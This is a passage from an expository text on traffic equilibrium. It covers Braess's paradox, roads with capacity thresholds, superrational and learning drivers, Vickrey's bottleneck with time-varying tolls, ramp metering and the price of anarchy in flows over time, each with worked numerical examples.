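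*Braess' Paradox in Uniform Affine Grid Networks* (Lu and Miller, 2026) comes closer to the planner's question. It studies rectangular street grids that drivers cross from one corner to the opposite one, always moving towards the destination. Travel time depends on traffic through the same straight-line formula on every existing street, but the new road may have a different straight-line formula. Lu and Miller counted the positions in which a new road could cause the paradox for at least some choice of formulas. Square grids smaller than 7 by 7 blocks have none. Among all grids of up to 100 by 100 blocks, the share of such positions never exceeds about 4%, and it is highest in grids about twice as long as they are wide. The possible harm is also smaller. Its upper limit approaches 21% in large square grids and approaches a third only in long, thin ones.

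These figures probably understate the risk in a real city, because Braess's network depends on the difference between roads that clog and roads that don't, and a grid of identical streets removes most of that difference. Lu and Miller's criterion is still a useful guide. In their grids, a new road can do harm only if it leads to a junction that is fewer blocks from the destination but has more delay from traffic still ahead. Braess's link is similar. Before it opens, drivers at A have 45 minutes of clear road ahead of them, while drivers at B have only 20 minutes to go, all of it caused by traffic.

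## Predicting the use of a fast route with a capacity threshold

On the roads in Braess's network that can get congested, each extra car adds a little delay. Other fast routes flow freely up to a certain load, called the capacity threshold. Beyond that load, one more car makes traffic break down, and travel time rises sharply for everyone on the route.

Suppose 100 drivers make the same trip every morning. A slow road takes 30 minutes regardless of traffic. A fast road takes 10 minutes if up to 40 drivers use it, but 40 minutes for everyone on it if 41 or more do. Most methods of predicting the drivers' choices put about 40 of them on the fast road, but the predicted average journey ranges from 22 minutes, the best possible, to 30, which is no better than having no fast road. An analyst can therefore get the load right and the travel time badly wrong, because the travel time also depends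 on how drivers choose and what happens at the threshold.

### Forty places for 100 drivers

We first assume that each driver has settled on one road. If fewer than 40 use the fast road, anyone on the slow road can save 20 minutes by switching. If more than 40 use it, each of them would save 10 minutes by leaving. With exactly 40, nobody can gain by switching, because a driver who left the slow road would become the forty-first user of the fast one and need 40 minutes.

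When x drivers use the fast road, total travel time is 3,000 − 20x minutes up to the threshold and 3,000 + 10x beyond it. The total is lowest at x = 40, at 2,200 minutes, or 22 per driver. So every equilibrium of this kind is optimal.

The model cannot predict which 40 of the 100 drivers will use the fast road. There are about 1.4 × 10^28 ways to choose them, and each is an equilibrium. If everyone starts on the slow road and drivers switch one at a time, the first 40 to switch stay on the fast road permanently, and the other 60 take three times as long every morning.

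A rota that gave each driver the fast road on two mornings in five would be fairer, since everyone would average 22 minutes. On Pigou's two roads, half the drivers had a reason to break a rota every morning. Here, a driver who takes the fast road out of turn while everyone else keeps to the rota needs 40 minutes instead of 30.

But that deterrent depends on all 40 drivers turning up. Suppose each of them stays at home on 2% of mornings, independently of the others. At least one place is then free on 55% of mornings, and a driver who ignores the rota expects a trip of 23.4 minutes. If each stays at home on only 1% of mornings, ignoring the rota still makes the expected trip slightly longer than following it. In practice, a rota for a road with a threshold would probably need a barrier or a booking system.

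### When every driver randomises

Drivers who have no rota or settled habits may all behave alike. At equilibrium, they can all choose at random, each taking the fast road with the same probability p. They can't all be certain to take the same road, since the other road would then be quicker.

Let X be the number of the other 99 drivers who take the fast road. A driver who joins them needs 10 minutes if X is at most 39 and 40 minutes otherwise, so he expects

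10 + 30·P(X ≥ 40).

A driver will choose at random only if his expected time on the fast road equals the 30 minutes of the slow road, which requires P(X ≥ 40) = 2/3, where X is the number of other drivers on the fast road. Since X follows a binomial distribution with 99 trials, each driver takes the fast road with probability p ≈ 0.421. On average, 42 drivers take it, and the load exceeds the threshold on 62% of mornings. Drivers who take the fast road find it congested more often than that, two times in three, because more of them are on it on the mornings when the load exceeds the threshold.

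Everyone expects a 30-minute trip, just as they would if the fast road didn't exist. This result doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. Drivers randomise between a road that can get congested and one that always takes the same time only if both take equally long on average, so the congestible road saves them no time on average.

### The best rule for everyone to follow

If all drivers must use the same probability, 0.421 is a poor choice. With P(X ≥ 40) again the chance that a driver on the fast road finds it slow, the average trip takes

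30 − 20p + 30p·P(X ≥ 40)

minutes. Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging gives

10 + 30·P(X ≥ 40) + 1,200·P(X = 40) = 30.

The first two terms are the driver's own expected time, as before. The third is the expected delay he causes other drivers. If exactly 40 others are on the fast road, his arrival adds 30 minutes to each of their trips, or 1,200 minutes in all. This is the usual marginal-cost condition for an optimum, applied to a road where the full delay begins as soon as traffic passes the threshold. The solution is p ≈ 0.317.

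| Probability of taking the fast road | Average number on it | Mornings above the threshold | Average minutes per driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 30.0 | 1% | 24.2 |
| 0.317 | 31.7 | 3% | 24.1 |
| 0.400 | 40.0 | 46% | 28.1 |
| 0.421 | 42.1 | 62% | 30.0 |
| 0.500 | 50.0 | 97% | 34.7 |

The best common rule leaves about eight places empty on a typical morning as a safety margin. Aiming for an average of exactly 40 drivers would be much worse, because the load would then exceed the threshold on almost half of all days.

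Random choice is less wasteful with more drivers, because chance variations grow more slowly than the number of drivers. With 1,000 drivers and 400 places, the average trip is shortest, at 22.8 minutes, when each driver takes the fast route with a probability of about 0.36. In the equilibrium where everyone randomises, the average trip still takes 30 minutes.

### Superrational drivers

Suppose you are one of the 100 drivers and the other 99 follow the best common rule. If you take the fast road every morning, your expected travel time is 11.3 minutes, compared with 24.1 if you follow the rule too. The rule is therefore not an equilibrium in ordinary game theory, because any driver can gain by abandoning it while the others follow it.

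Hofstadter (1985), a cognitive scientist who first made the case in his columns for *Scientific American*, argued that such a driver overlooks the fact that drivers in identical positions who all reason correctly must reach the same conclusion, just as two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. A driver who reasons his way to "always take the fast road" should therefore expect the other 99 to do the same, and all of them will need 40 minutes. He should compare only outcomes in which everybody follows the same rule, and pick the best. Hofstadter called people superrational if they reason like this and know that the others do too.

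His Platonia Dilemma shows why the common rule may have to involve chance. One of 20 people can win a prize by sending a telegram, but only if none of the others sends one. If all 20 reach the same definite decision, nobody wins. If each sends a telegram with probability 1/20, there is about a 38% chance that exactly one person does, and each has almost a 2% chance of winning.

Many readers objected that someone whose die comes up wrong has nothing to lose by sending the telegram anyway. The same objection applies to a driver whose draw sends him to the slow road, because he could save almost 19 minutes, on average, by ignoring it. Hofstadter replied that a person who ignores the die after a bad roll never decided to obey it. He imagined a button that rolls the die and acts on the result at once, for people who don't trust their willpower.

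This reply explains what it means to adopt the rule, but doesn't show that a driver should. That depends on whether his own decision is evidence of what other drivers will decide. Hofstadter claimed that people's choices follow from the same reasoning, so each is evidence of the other, but he didn't claim that one causes the other. Someone who accepts this but thinks only the effects of a choice matter will still take the fast road, because his choice doesn't affect what the other drivers do.

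Hofstadter's own experiments suggest that few people reason superrationally. He sent a many-person Prisoner's Dilemma to friends, in which each would receive $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Fourteen defected and received $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. Some of the six had motives other than superrationality, such as one who didn't want to be recorded in print as a defector.

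He then offered the magazine's readers a lottery with a prize of $1 million divided by the total number of entries. A reader could claim any number of entries on a single postcard. Hofstadter estimated that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully. If they had all followed the same rule, the best one would have been for each to enter once with probability 1/6,667, for an expected prize of nearly $520,000. More than 2,000 people replied. The 1,133 who entered just once would alone have cut the prize to under $900. Another 14 people claimed a googolplex of entries, a 1 followed by a googol of zeros, which reduced the prize to practically zero.

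Superrationality is therefore a poor predictor of how strangers will drive. Its assumptions fit better when every car runs the same program on the same information, because the program's designer chooses for all of them at once. But if the cars can also exchange messages or follow a common timetable, the designer can do better than the random rule by assigning exactly 40 cars to the fast road.

### El Farol and market-entry games

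Drivers who make the same trip every day can also learn from experience. The economist W. Brian Arthur studied a similar problem in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). The problem is named after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide whether to go to the bar, which is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come. Arthur pointed out that no forecast can be right if everyone shares it. If everyone expects fewer than 60 people, everyone will go, and if everyone expects 60 or more, nobody will.

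In his computer simulation, each person had several simple forecasting rules, such as assuming that attendance would be the same as last week. Each person acted on whichever of their rules had recently been most accurate. Attendance kept changing from week to week, but its average settled near 60.

The bar and the fast road both have a threshold, beyond which everyone present is worse off than those who stayed away. Arthur's result suggests that simple learning can bring the average load close to the threshold without any rota or superrational argument. But an average near the threshold isn't enough to keep travel times low. The table shows that drivers who independently aim for an average of 40 need 28.1 minutes, and so lose about three quarters of the 8 minutes that the fast road could save them. To avoid that loss, they would also have to stop the load from varying from day to day.

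Economists have tested how well people coordinate in market-entry games. Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995), in *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players*, used groups of 20. In each round, they announced a market capacity c, an odd number from 1 to 19, and the players decided separately whether to enter. Anyone who stayed out earned 1 unit. If m players entered, each of them earned

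1 + 2(c − m).

If each player has settled on a choice, either c or c − 1 players enter at equilibrium. If all randomise alike, each enters with probability (c − 1)/19. The number of entrants closely followed the announced capacity c, although the players could not communicate. Daniel Kahneman had seen the same pattern in earlier experiments and remarked that, to a psychologist, it looked like magic. Individual players did not behave as either equilibrium predicts. They differed widely in how often they entered, and many kept changing their choices, but their deviations largely cancelled out.

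These experiments are good evidence that groups can find the equilibrium load, but weaker evidence that they will do well on a road with a threshold, because the penalty for a mistake is so different. In the market, one entrant too many lowers the payoff of each of the others by only 2 units, while the forty-first driver delays each of the others by 30 minutes.

The group also earns less than it could when the number of entrants matches the capacity. With a capacity of 9, nine entrants earn 1 unit each, the same as those who stayed out, so the group earns 20 units. If only four or five had entered, it would have earned 60. The market resembles Pigou's narrow road in this respect.

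### A steep rise in place of a jump

On a real road, a single car is unlikely to raise everyone's travel time from 10 minutes to 40. If each driver beyond the fortieth instead adds 7.5 minutes, the fast road takes 17.5 minutes with 41 drivers, 25 with 42 and 32.5 with 43. At equilibrium 42 drivers use it, because a 43rd would take longer than on the slow road. The average trip across both roads then takes 27.9 minutes, so the two extra drivers eliminate almost three quarters of the possible saving.

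In the model where each driver has a negligible effect on traffic, the rest of the saving disappears too. Drivers move to the fast road until it takes 30 minutes, at a load of about 42.7. If travel time rose more steeply, the load would be closer to 40, but everyone would still need 30 minutes.

This gives a simple formula for the loss. Suppose the slow road always takes s minutes, and the fast road takes f minutes until it carries a share k of the drivers, after which its travel time rises steeply past s.

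1. At equilibrium, some drivers use the slow road because the fast one cannot carry everybody in less than s minutes. All drivers therefore need s minutes.
2. At the optimum, the fast road carries exactly the share k, because any further driver would delay all the others on it. The average is kf + (1 − k)s.
3. The price of anarchy is the first figure divided by the second:

s / (kf + (1 − k)s)

In the example, the ratio is 30/(4 + 18), or about 1.36. This exceeds 4/3, the limit when every road's travel time is a straight-line function of its traffic, because the fast road's travel-time curve has a bend.

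The waste is greatest when the fast road has room for almost everyone. If its threshold were 99 drivers instead of 40, the ratio would be 2.94, close to the upper limit of s/f = 3. All 100 drivers would need half an hour because the fast road carried one driver more than its threshold. With a threshold of 100, the ratio would drop to 1.

Modellers often replace a fixed capacity with a steep travel-time curve. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004) show in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* that this can make a large difference, though modellers often assume it makes little. In the paper's example, two units of traffic choose between a road that takes 1 unit of time but can carry only 1 unit of traffic, and a road that always takes 2. With a strict limit, half the traffic uses each road and total travel time is 3.

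We now replace the limit with a travel time of 1 + ε/(1 − x) at load x, where ε is a small positive number. This travel time rises to infinity as the road fills up. At equilibrium the first road carries 1 − ε and takes 2 units of time, so the total travel time is 4 however small ε is. With ε = 0.01, the two models' predictions differ by 1% for the load on the fast road and by a third for total travel time. Comparing the predicted load with traffic counts could not show which model is right.

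### Hard capacity limits

The difference of a third depends on what happens to the people who don't fit on the fast road. In a model with a strict limit, they go straight to the other road and delay nobody, whereas with the steep curve they keep taking the fast road until it is no faster than the other.

A strict limit also complicates the definition of equilibrium, starting with Wardrop's condition of equal travel times. If the 100 drivers of the earlier example are treated as a continuum, the fast road again takes 10 minutes with up to 40 drivers and 40 minutes with more. Its travel time is never 30 minutes, so no traffic pattern meets the condition.

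The more basic requirement, that no driver could save time by changing route alone, also fails, because one negligibly small driver doesn't change the load. When the fast road carries exactly 40, someone on the slow road could join it, leave the load at 40 and save 20 minutes. Su, Mehr and Sastry (2026), in *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations*, find that games with hard capacities, such as a limited number of landing slots for air taxis, may have no equilibrium for this reason. The problem comes from treating drivers as a continuum. With 100 separate drivers, the next one to join would raise the load to 41, and Rosenthal's potential guarantees an equilibrium.

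There are two ways to repair the definition for a continuum of drivers. In the first, which Correa and colleagues mainly use, a pattern is an equilibrium if no driver has a quicker route with room on all its roads. Full routes may be quicker, since nobody else can get onto them. The second requires that no group of drivers on the same route, however small, could save time by switching together. Even a tiny group would push the fast road over its threshold, so both definitions accept the pattern with 40 drivers on that road.

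The second definition can still fail when a road's travel time jumps. If the fast road were fast only at loads below 40, and slow at exactly 40, a continuum of drivers would have no equilibrium. At any load below 40, a small enough group could join the road and gain, while at 40 everyone on it would want to leave. Correa and colleagues report a similar example by Florian and Hearn. An analyst can avoid the problem by giving the road its lower travel time at the threshold.

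Strict limits can also create equilibria that are far worse than any in the same network without limits. Suppose Braess's network, with its link and 4,000 drivers, has a limit of 2,000 drivers on each short road and an added detour that takes 200 minutes. If 2,000 drivers use both short roads and the link, their trip takes 40 minutes and both short roads are full. Every route except the detour uses at least one short road, so the other 2,000 drivers have to take the detour. The average trip takes 120 minutes.

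If nobody used the link, all 4,000 drivers could take the old routes and need 65 minutes each. That pattern is also an equilibrium, and it is the optimum. The bad equilibrium gets worse without limit as the detour gets longer. Correa and colleagues use a network of this form to show that the price of anarchy has no upper bound once roads have capacities, even if travel times rise linearly with traffic.

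They also prove that at least one equilibrium still satisfies the earlier bounds. This equilibrium minimises Beckmann's potential over the patterns that respect the capacities. Moving traffic from this minimum towards any other permitted pattern cannot lower the potential. So if each road kept its travel time at the minimum, no permitted pattern would have a lower total travel time. The short proof of the 4/3 limit began with this same step, and its remaining steps don't involve capacities. For straight-line curves, the total travel time at this equilibrium is therefore at most 4/3 of that in the best permitted pattern.

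The guarantee is useful to someone who can steer drivers towards a particular equilibrium. It doesn't predict what traffic will do, because the definition allows traffic to settle in a worse equilibrium. It also doesn't hold for every kind of network. *An Equilibrium Model for Schedule-Based Transit Networks with Hard Vehicle Capacities* (2024) proves that timetabled public transport with limited room on each vehicle always has an equilibrium, but that even the best one can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum.

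The minimisation also gives each full road what economists call a shadow price, the extra travel time that would make drivers stay within its capacity by choice. For the fast road with 40 places, it is 20 minutes, the difference between 10 and 30. *Side-Constrained Dynamic Traffic Equilibria* (2022) notes that researchers interpret shadow prices either as tolls or as delays in a queue.

The two interpretations give different average travel times. If 40 drivers each queue for 20 minutes, they lose 800 minutes in total, and the average trip for all 100 drivers rises from 22 minutes to 30. If they instead pay a toll worth 20 minutes to them, they are no better off, but someone receives the money and the average trip stays at 22 minutes. A forecast that applies a strict limit and leaves out the queue therefore underestimates travel time unless a toll, a barrier or a booking system keeps the surplus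 traffic away.

Another approach, stable dynamics, has no travel-time curve. A road takes its normal time until it is full, and then the time rises until no more drivers want to use it. *Primal-Dual Gradient Methods for Searching Network Equilibria in Combined Models* (2023) points out that, unlike in Beckmann's model, the loads alone then don't determine the travel times. The same 40 drivers on the fast road take 30 minutes if the alternative takes 30, and 50 minutes if it takes 50. Like other static models, stable dynamics doesn't represent how queues grow and shrink over the rush hour.

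### When extra capacity saves no time

The benefit of enlarging the fast road also depends on which assumption is right. Suppose engineers raise its threshold from 40 drivers to 60. If drivers have settled roles and fill the road exactly to its threshold, the average trip falls from 22 minutes to 18. If travel time rises steeply beyond the threshold and drivers keep joining the road until the trip takes 30 minutes, it takes 30 minutes both before and after the change. This is another example of the Pigou–Knight–Downs paradox, in which new traffic cancels the benefit of new capacity.

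The paradox can occur without a threshold. Suppose 1,000 drivers can cross a river by a bridge that takes 10 + 10·F/C minutes when F of them use it, where C measures its capacity. Another route always takes 15 minutes. As long as some drivers use the other route, the bridge must take 15 minutes too, so F = C/2. Widening the bridge then brings more drivers onto it but saves nobody any time. The other route is empty once C reaches 2,000, and journeys get shorter only beyond that point.

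| Bridge capacity C | Drivers on the bridge at equilibrium | Minutes for everyone | Drivers on the bridge at the optimum | Average minutes at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 15 | 125 | 14.69 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 15 | 250 | 14.38 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 15 | 500 | 13.75 |
| 2,500 | 1,000 | 14 | 625 | 13.44 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 12.5 | 1,000 | 12.5 |

A planner who could assign routes would benefit from every increase in capacity, because at the optimum the bridge is always quicker than the alternative. An appraiser who assumed that the original 500 drivers would stay on the bridge when C doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 would predict that each would save 2.5 minutes.

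The result is this extreme only because the other route never congests. McDonald notes that if both roads are congested, widening one does reduce travel times. Suppose the other route takes 12.5 + G/200 minutes when G drivers use it. With C = 1,000, half the drivers use each route and everyone needs 15 minutes, as before. Doubling C now moves 250 more drivers to the bridge, and everyone's trip falls to 13.75 minutes. The other route speeds up as drivers leave it, so the two travel times become equal at a lower level. Before applying the paradox to a real bridge, an analyst should check how much the alternative routes would speed up if they lost some traffic.

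People can also change when and how they travel. Anthony Downs described a "triple convergence" on an enlarged motorway, in which people switch to it from other roads, other times of day and public transport. McDonald points out that traffic may then be as slow as ever at the busiest time, but the rush hour can be shorter and the hours around it less congested. Comparing only peak travel times would miss these benefits.

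If the alternative is a train, widening the road can even make everyone's trip longer. Trains usually run more often when they have more passengers, which shortens the wait. Suppose the train takes 15 minutes door to door when all 1,000 people use it, and 1 minute more for every 200 who drive. With a bridge capacity of 500, a third of them drive and everyone's trip takes 16.7 minutes. When the capacity doubles, some passengers switch to driving, which makes the train service worse, so more switch, until all 1,000 drive and the trip takes 20 minutes. The bridge would need three times its original capacity to bring the trip back to 16.7 minutes.

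This is the Downs–Thomson paradox. According to *The Downs–Thomson paradox with imperfect mode substitutes and alternative transit administration regimes* (2016), the standard analysis relies on strict assumptions, including fixed total demand and travellers who regard the car and public transport as perfect substitutes. The example makes both assumptions. People who strongly prefer one mode would switch less readily, which would weaken the spiral.

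There is some evidence that extra road capacity fills up. Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2009, *Network architecture and traffic flows*) found that players in the laboratory changed routes in a way that undermined the short-term gains from an improved road. Duranton and Turner (2011, *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*) found that the distance people drive on interstate highways in US metropolitan areas rises in proportion to the total length of the highways' lanes. If a city has 10% more lane-kilometres, people drive about 10% more kilometres on them, so each lane is about as busy as before.

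That agrees with the paradox's prediction for congestion, but some of the added distance may come from trips that people would not otherwise have made, rather than from drivers switching from other roads. Those trips are worth something to the people who make them, so a new lane can have benefits that travel times don't measure, even if traffic stays as slow as before.

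## Queues at a bottleneck when drivers choose when to leave

The models so far mostly fix departure times and let drivers choose only a route, but commuters can also avoid a jam by leaving earlier or later. The economist William Vickrey modelled that choice on a single road in 1969. In a static model with one road and fixed demand, there is nothing to improve, but in Vickrey's model selfish timing doubles the total cost of the rush hour.

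### Vickrey's bottleneck

The road has a bottleneck, such as a bridge, that lets through at most s cars an hour. Nobody is delayed until cars arrive faster than that. Then a queue grows, and each car waits for those ahead of it to pass. The delay depends on how long cars have been arriving faster than the bottleneck can let them through, rather than on the load, as it did on the fast road with a capacity threshold, where drivers chose only a route.

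N drivers all want to reach work at the same time, t*. They can't all pass through the bottleneck at once, so they trade off waiting in the queue against arriving early or late. An hour in the queue costs a driver α, an hour of arriving early costs β, and an hour of arriving late costs γ. The model leaves out driving time on an empty road, which is the same for everyone.

We can find the equilibrium cost without working out the queue:

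1. Every driver must bear the same cost, since otherwise somebody would gain by copying a cheaper departure time.
2. The first driver meets no queue. Neither does the last, because if he did, he could leave home later and still arrive at the same time. If the first is E hours early and the last L hours late, their costs are βE and γL, so βE = γL.
3. The bottleneck is busy from the first arrival to the last, since any gap would let somebody arrive closer to t* without queueing. Hence E + L = N/s.
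4. Solving the two equations gives E = γ/(β + γ)·N/s. Each driver's cost, βE, is therefore

δN/s, where δ = βγ/(β + γ).

Small (2015), in *The Bottleneck Model*, notes that modellers often set β at half α and γ at twice α, based on estimates he published in 1982. If we measure all costs in minutes of queueing, α is 1, β is 0.5, γ is 2 and δ is 0.4.

Suppose 6,000 drivers want to be at work at 9:00 and the bottleneck lets through 3,000 an hour. The rush lasts 120 minutes, so each driver loses the equivalent of 0.4 × 120 = 48 minutes.

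| Joins the queue | Minutes in the queue | Arrives | Cost of arriving early or late | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:24 | 0 | 7:24 | 48 | 48 |
| 7:48 | 24 | 8:12 | 24 | 48 |
| 8:12 | 48 | 9:00 | 0 | 48 |
| 8:48 | 24 | 9:12 | 24 | 48 |
| 9:24 | 0 | 9:24 | 48 | 48 |

These waits arise when drivers join the queue at a rate of 6,000 an hour until 8:12, when it contains 2,400 cars, and at 1,000 an hour after that. The wait rises steadily to 48 minutes and then falls steadily to zero, so it averages 24 minutes. Queueing makes up half of the total cost of 288,000 minutes. The other half comes from arriving at the wrong time, which Small points out is left out of measurements of travel time.

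The value of queueing time, α, does not appear in the formula. If drivers disliked queueing twice as much, they would spread out their departures until the longest wait was 24 minutes instead of 48, and the queue would cost them as much as before. Doubling the capacity would halve the length of the rush and each driver's cost, but waits would build up at the same pace. The model works only if β is smaller than α, because drivers who would rather queue than be early have no reason to spread out as the table shows.

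The even split between queueing and bad timing depends on everyone wanting to arrive at the same moment. Vickrey spread the desired times evenly over a period, and Small finds it curious that most later work did not. *Urban Transportation Economics* (Small and Verhoef, 2005) gives a formula for Vickrey's version. If the 6,000 desired times are spread over an hour, the average cost falls from 48 to 36 minutes, but drivers still queue for an average of 24 minutes, which is two thirds of the cost.

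### A toll that removes the queue

The queue wastes time without getting anyone to work sooner, because the bottleneck lets through 3,000 cars an hour with or without it. Vickrey proposed a toll that changes over the rush hour and equals the value of the waiting time it replaces. In the example, the toll starts at zero for a driver who arrives at 7:24, rises to the value of 48 minutes of waiting at 9:00 and falls to zero at 9:24.

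Drivers then reach the bottleneck at exactly 3,000 an hour, so no queue forms, and they arrive at their destinations at the same times as before. The total cost, excluding tolls, falls from 288,000 minutes to 144,000. No timetable could do better, since the bottleneck is working at full capacity around the time everyone wants to arrive. The price of anarchy is therefore 2 if the cost of arriving early or late is included.

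As with the toll on Pigou's narrow road, the whole benefit is the revenue, because drivers pay, on average, what 24 minutes of their time is worth instead of waiting that long. A toll that stays the same all day could not remove the queue, because it gives drivers no reason to leave at a different time. Small adds that a casual observer might see traffic flowing freely and wrongly conclude the road no longer needs a toll.

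When drivers differ, the toll can also improve the order in which they travel. Suppose an hour of queueing costs one driver $60 and another $15, while an hour of arriving early costs them $20 and $10. Without a toll, the first driver will travel early to avoid the worst of the queue, because an hour of earliness costs that driver only a third as much as an hour of queueing, compared with two thirds for the second driver. Sending the second driver early instead would cost $10 an hour rather than $20, and the toll produces this order. Van den Berg and Verhoef (2010), in *The Distributional Effects of Road Pricing with Heterogeneity in Values of Time*, find that such a toll can leave a majority of travellers better off even if none of the revenue goes back to them.

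### How widening a road upstream can raise the total cost

In Braess's paradox, a new road slows traffic because drivers change routes. *Properties of Dynamic Traffic Equilibrium Involving Bottlenecks, Including a Paradox and Metering* (Arnott, de Palma and Lindsey, 1993) showed that extra capacity can also raise total costs when routes are fixed and drivers choose only when to travel. The paper studied a corridor with two groups of drivers, where adding capacity at an upstream bottleneck can worsen congestion downstream.

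Vickrey's model can produce an example with the same bottleneck of 3,000 cars an hour, the same 9:00 start, and the same costs of queueing and bad timing. Of the 6,000 drivers, 4,000 now come from the suburbs and must first pass through another bottleneck upstream. The other 2,000 live in town and join the road between the two bottlenecks.

| Upstream capacity, cars an hour | Cost per suburban driver | Cost per town driver | Total cost in minutes |
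|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 49.0 | 36.4 | 268,800 |
| 3,000 | 48 | 40 | 272,000 |
| 3,500 or more | 48 | 48 | 288,000 |

With an upstream capacity of 3,000, a suburban driver who arrives at 9:00 waits 8 minutes at the first bottleneck and 40 at the second. A town driver who arrives at the same time waits only at the second, for 40 minutes. When engineers widen the upstream bottleneck to 3,500, the 8-minute queue moves downstream, where the town drivers have to wait in it too. The 2,000 town drivers each wait 8 minutes longer, and nobody benefits, because the suburban drivers still wait 48 minutes in all.

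Arnott and his colleagues trace the paradox to drivers not paying for the congestion they cause. With the best possible tolls at both bottlenecks, widening one could not raise the total, because the old traffic pattern would still be available. Without tolls, holding traffic back upstream can reduce the total. Narrowing the upstream bottleneck from 3,000 to 2,700 cars an hour lowers it further, although each suburban driver loses a minute. Arnott and his colleagues find that the best upstream capacity is never larger than the best downstream capacity.

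### The capacity drop and ramp metering

In Vickrey's model, a bottleneck lets through as many cars an hour with a queue as without one. But on some motorways, throughput falls once a queue has formed, an effect engineers call the capacity drop. A common explanation is that drivers leave larger gaps as they accelerate out of a queue. In 1999 Michael Cassidy and Robert Bertini reported measurements from two bottlenecks in and near Toronto, where the flow out of the queue could be about 10% lower than the flow just before the queue formed.

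A drop of that size would lower the capacity in the single-bottleneck example from 3,000 to 2,700 cars an hour. The rush would last 133 minutes instead of 120, and each driver's cost would rise from 48 minutes to 53.3. Vickrey's toll would then cut the total cost by more than half, because removing the queue would also restore the lost capacity.

Ramp meters, traffic lights that let cars onto a motorway a few at a time, are a more common way of preventing the queue. Whether they save time depends largely on the capacity drop. An article in Access Magazine compares a motorway to a stadium where people from the bleachers and the reserved seats leave by the same passage. If an employee holds back the people from the bleachers, those from the reserved seats get out sooner. But if the passage still lets out the same number of people per minute, this only shifts delay from one group to the other.

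The same is true of the single bottleneck if its capacity is constant. Meters would move the queue from the motorway to the entrances, and each driver would still lose 48 minutes. With a 10% drop in capacity, meters that kept the motorway flowing at 3,000 cars an hour would save each driver 5.3 minutes, or 32,000 minutes in total.

However, capacity may not drop at every bottleneck. *Two Empirical Tests of Hypercongestion* uses detailed speed and flow data from three motorway bottlenecks in California. One test isolates the effect of demand on capacity, and the other measures whether capacity changes when a queue starts to form. Neither test shows a drop at any site, and the data are good enough to rule out even small drops.

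Isolating the effect of demand matters because lower capacity can cause a queue, as when a car stalls. Anyone who simply compared hours with and without queues would then wrongly blame the queue for the lower flow. Three sites without a drop can't show that Toronto's bottlenecks had none, but they are a good reason not to assume a 10% drop elsewhere. An engineer who justifies meters by the capacity drop should measure it at the bottleneck in question. Even without a drop, metering can help where holding back one group of drivers relieves another, as in the corridor with two bottlenecks.

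### The price of anarchy when queues build up over time

Computer scientists have extended Vickrey's queues to whole networks in a model called flows over time. Each road has a fixed driving time and a capacity, and a queue forms at its entrance when traffic exceeds the capacity. In the basic version, drivers leave one origin at a constant rate, choose only their routes, and correctly foresee the queues they will meet.

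*On the Price of Anarchy for Flows over Time* (Correa, Cristi and Oosterwijk, 2021) gives an example on Braess's network. Suppose 2,000 drivers set out at 1,000 an hour. The short roads now take no time but let through only 500 cars an hour each, the long roads take an hour, and the link from A to B is instant.

In the first hour, everyone heads for A and the link, and the wait on the first short road grows to an hour. The long road to B is then just as quick, so half of the drivers in the second hour take it. They meet the others at B, where a second queue grows. The last driver's trip takes two hours and ends four hours after the first driver set out. Closing the link would split the drivers evenly between the two old routes from the beginning, and the last would arrive after three hours. The ratio of the two arrival times is 4/3.

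The ratio here compares the times at which the last driver arrives. Correa and colleagues prove that it never exceeds 4/3 for parallel routes that share no roads. On any network, it is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, if drivers enter no faster than they would under the best plan. Ramp meters could enforce this limit on entry. Koch and Skutella showed that the ratio can be arbitrarily large if we instead count how many drivers arrive by a deadline.

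Correa and colleagues argued that the limit of 1.58 would hold without any control of the inflow if a "monotonicity conjecture" were true, namely that sending the same number of drivers into a network at a faster rate never delays the last arrival. They tested the conjecture by computer on 1,024 versions of Braess's network and found no exception. But *Optimizing the Steady-State Travel Time of Nash Flows over Time* (Dahlmeier, Paschmanns and colleagues, 2026) reports that Correa published a counterexample in October 2026. The conjecture remains open for series-parallel networks.

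The counterexample invalidates the argument for a general limit of 1.58, but it does not show that the ratio ever exceeds 1.58. Graf, Ritter and Vargas Koch write in *Long-term Behavior of Nash Flows over Time with Tolls* (2026) that bounds for general networks are known only if a planner may adjust some of the capacities. The 1.58 limit is therefore not guaranteed for a network whose inflow nobody controls.

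The last driver's arrival time can also understate a lasting loss. Suppose 2,000 drivers an hour choose between a 10-minute road that lets through 1,000 an hour and a 30-minute road with ample room. At first they all take the quick road. After 20 minutes its queue adds 20 minutes to the trip, and from then on half of the drivers use each road. This is also the best split, but the queue never clears, so everyone needs 30 minutes for as long as traffic keeps coming. A planner who had split the drivers evenly from the start would have kept the average at 20 minutes. Yet the last driver arrives only 10 minutes later than under the best plan, however long the rush lasts.

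Scarsini, Schröder and Tomala (2016), in *Dynamic Atomic Congestion Games with Seasonal Flows*, find the same effect with a countable number of drivers. On parallel roads, drivers eventually divide as a planner would choose, but later drivers are still delayed by the queues that the first ones created. On some other networks with n junctions, long-run travel time in the worst equilibrium is n − 1 times the optimum, although another equilibrium of the same network is optimal.

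As in the Pigou–Knight–Downs paradox, widening the quick road from 1,000 to 1,900 cars an hour would eventually save nobody any time, but widening it past 2,000 would cut everyone's trip from 30 minutes to 10. Dahlmeier and colleagues prove that long-run travel time generally changes in such jumps. They also show that extra capacity can lengthen trips on general networks.

Braess's paradox is harder to rule out once queues build up over time. In the static model, it cannot occur in any series-parallel network. *Network Topology That Excludes Braess's Paradox and Maintains Monotonicity in Flows* (Chen, Deng and Wang, 2026) proves that with queues, closing a road can never shorten the longest trip if every junction between the origin and the destination has only one road leading out. After leaving the origin, traffic in such a network can merge but not divide. Joining several of these networks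 end to end does not introduce the paradox either. In every other network, closing a road would shorten the longest trip for some combination of capacities, driving times and inflow.

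## Estimating the loss in real cities

Worst-case bounds on the price of anarchy are of little use to a city planner, because the ratio in a single city varies with demand. For example, it can be high during the morning rush and exactly 1 at noon.

### How the loss depends on demand

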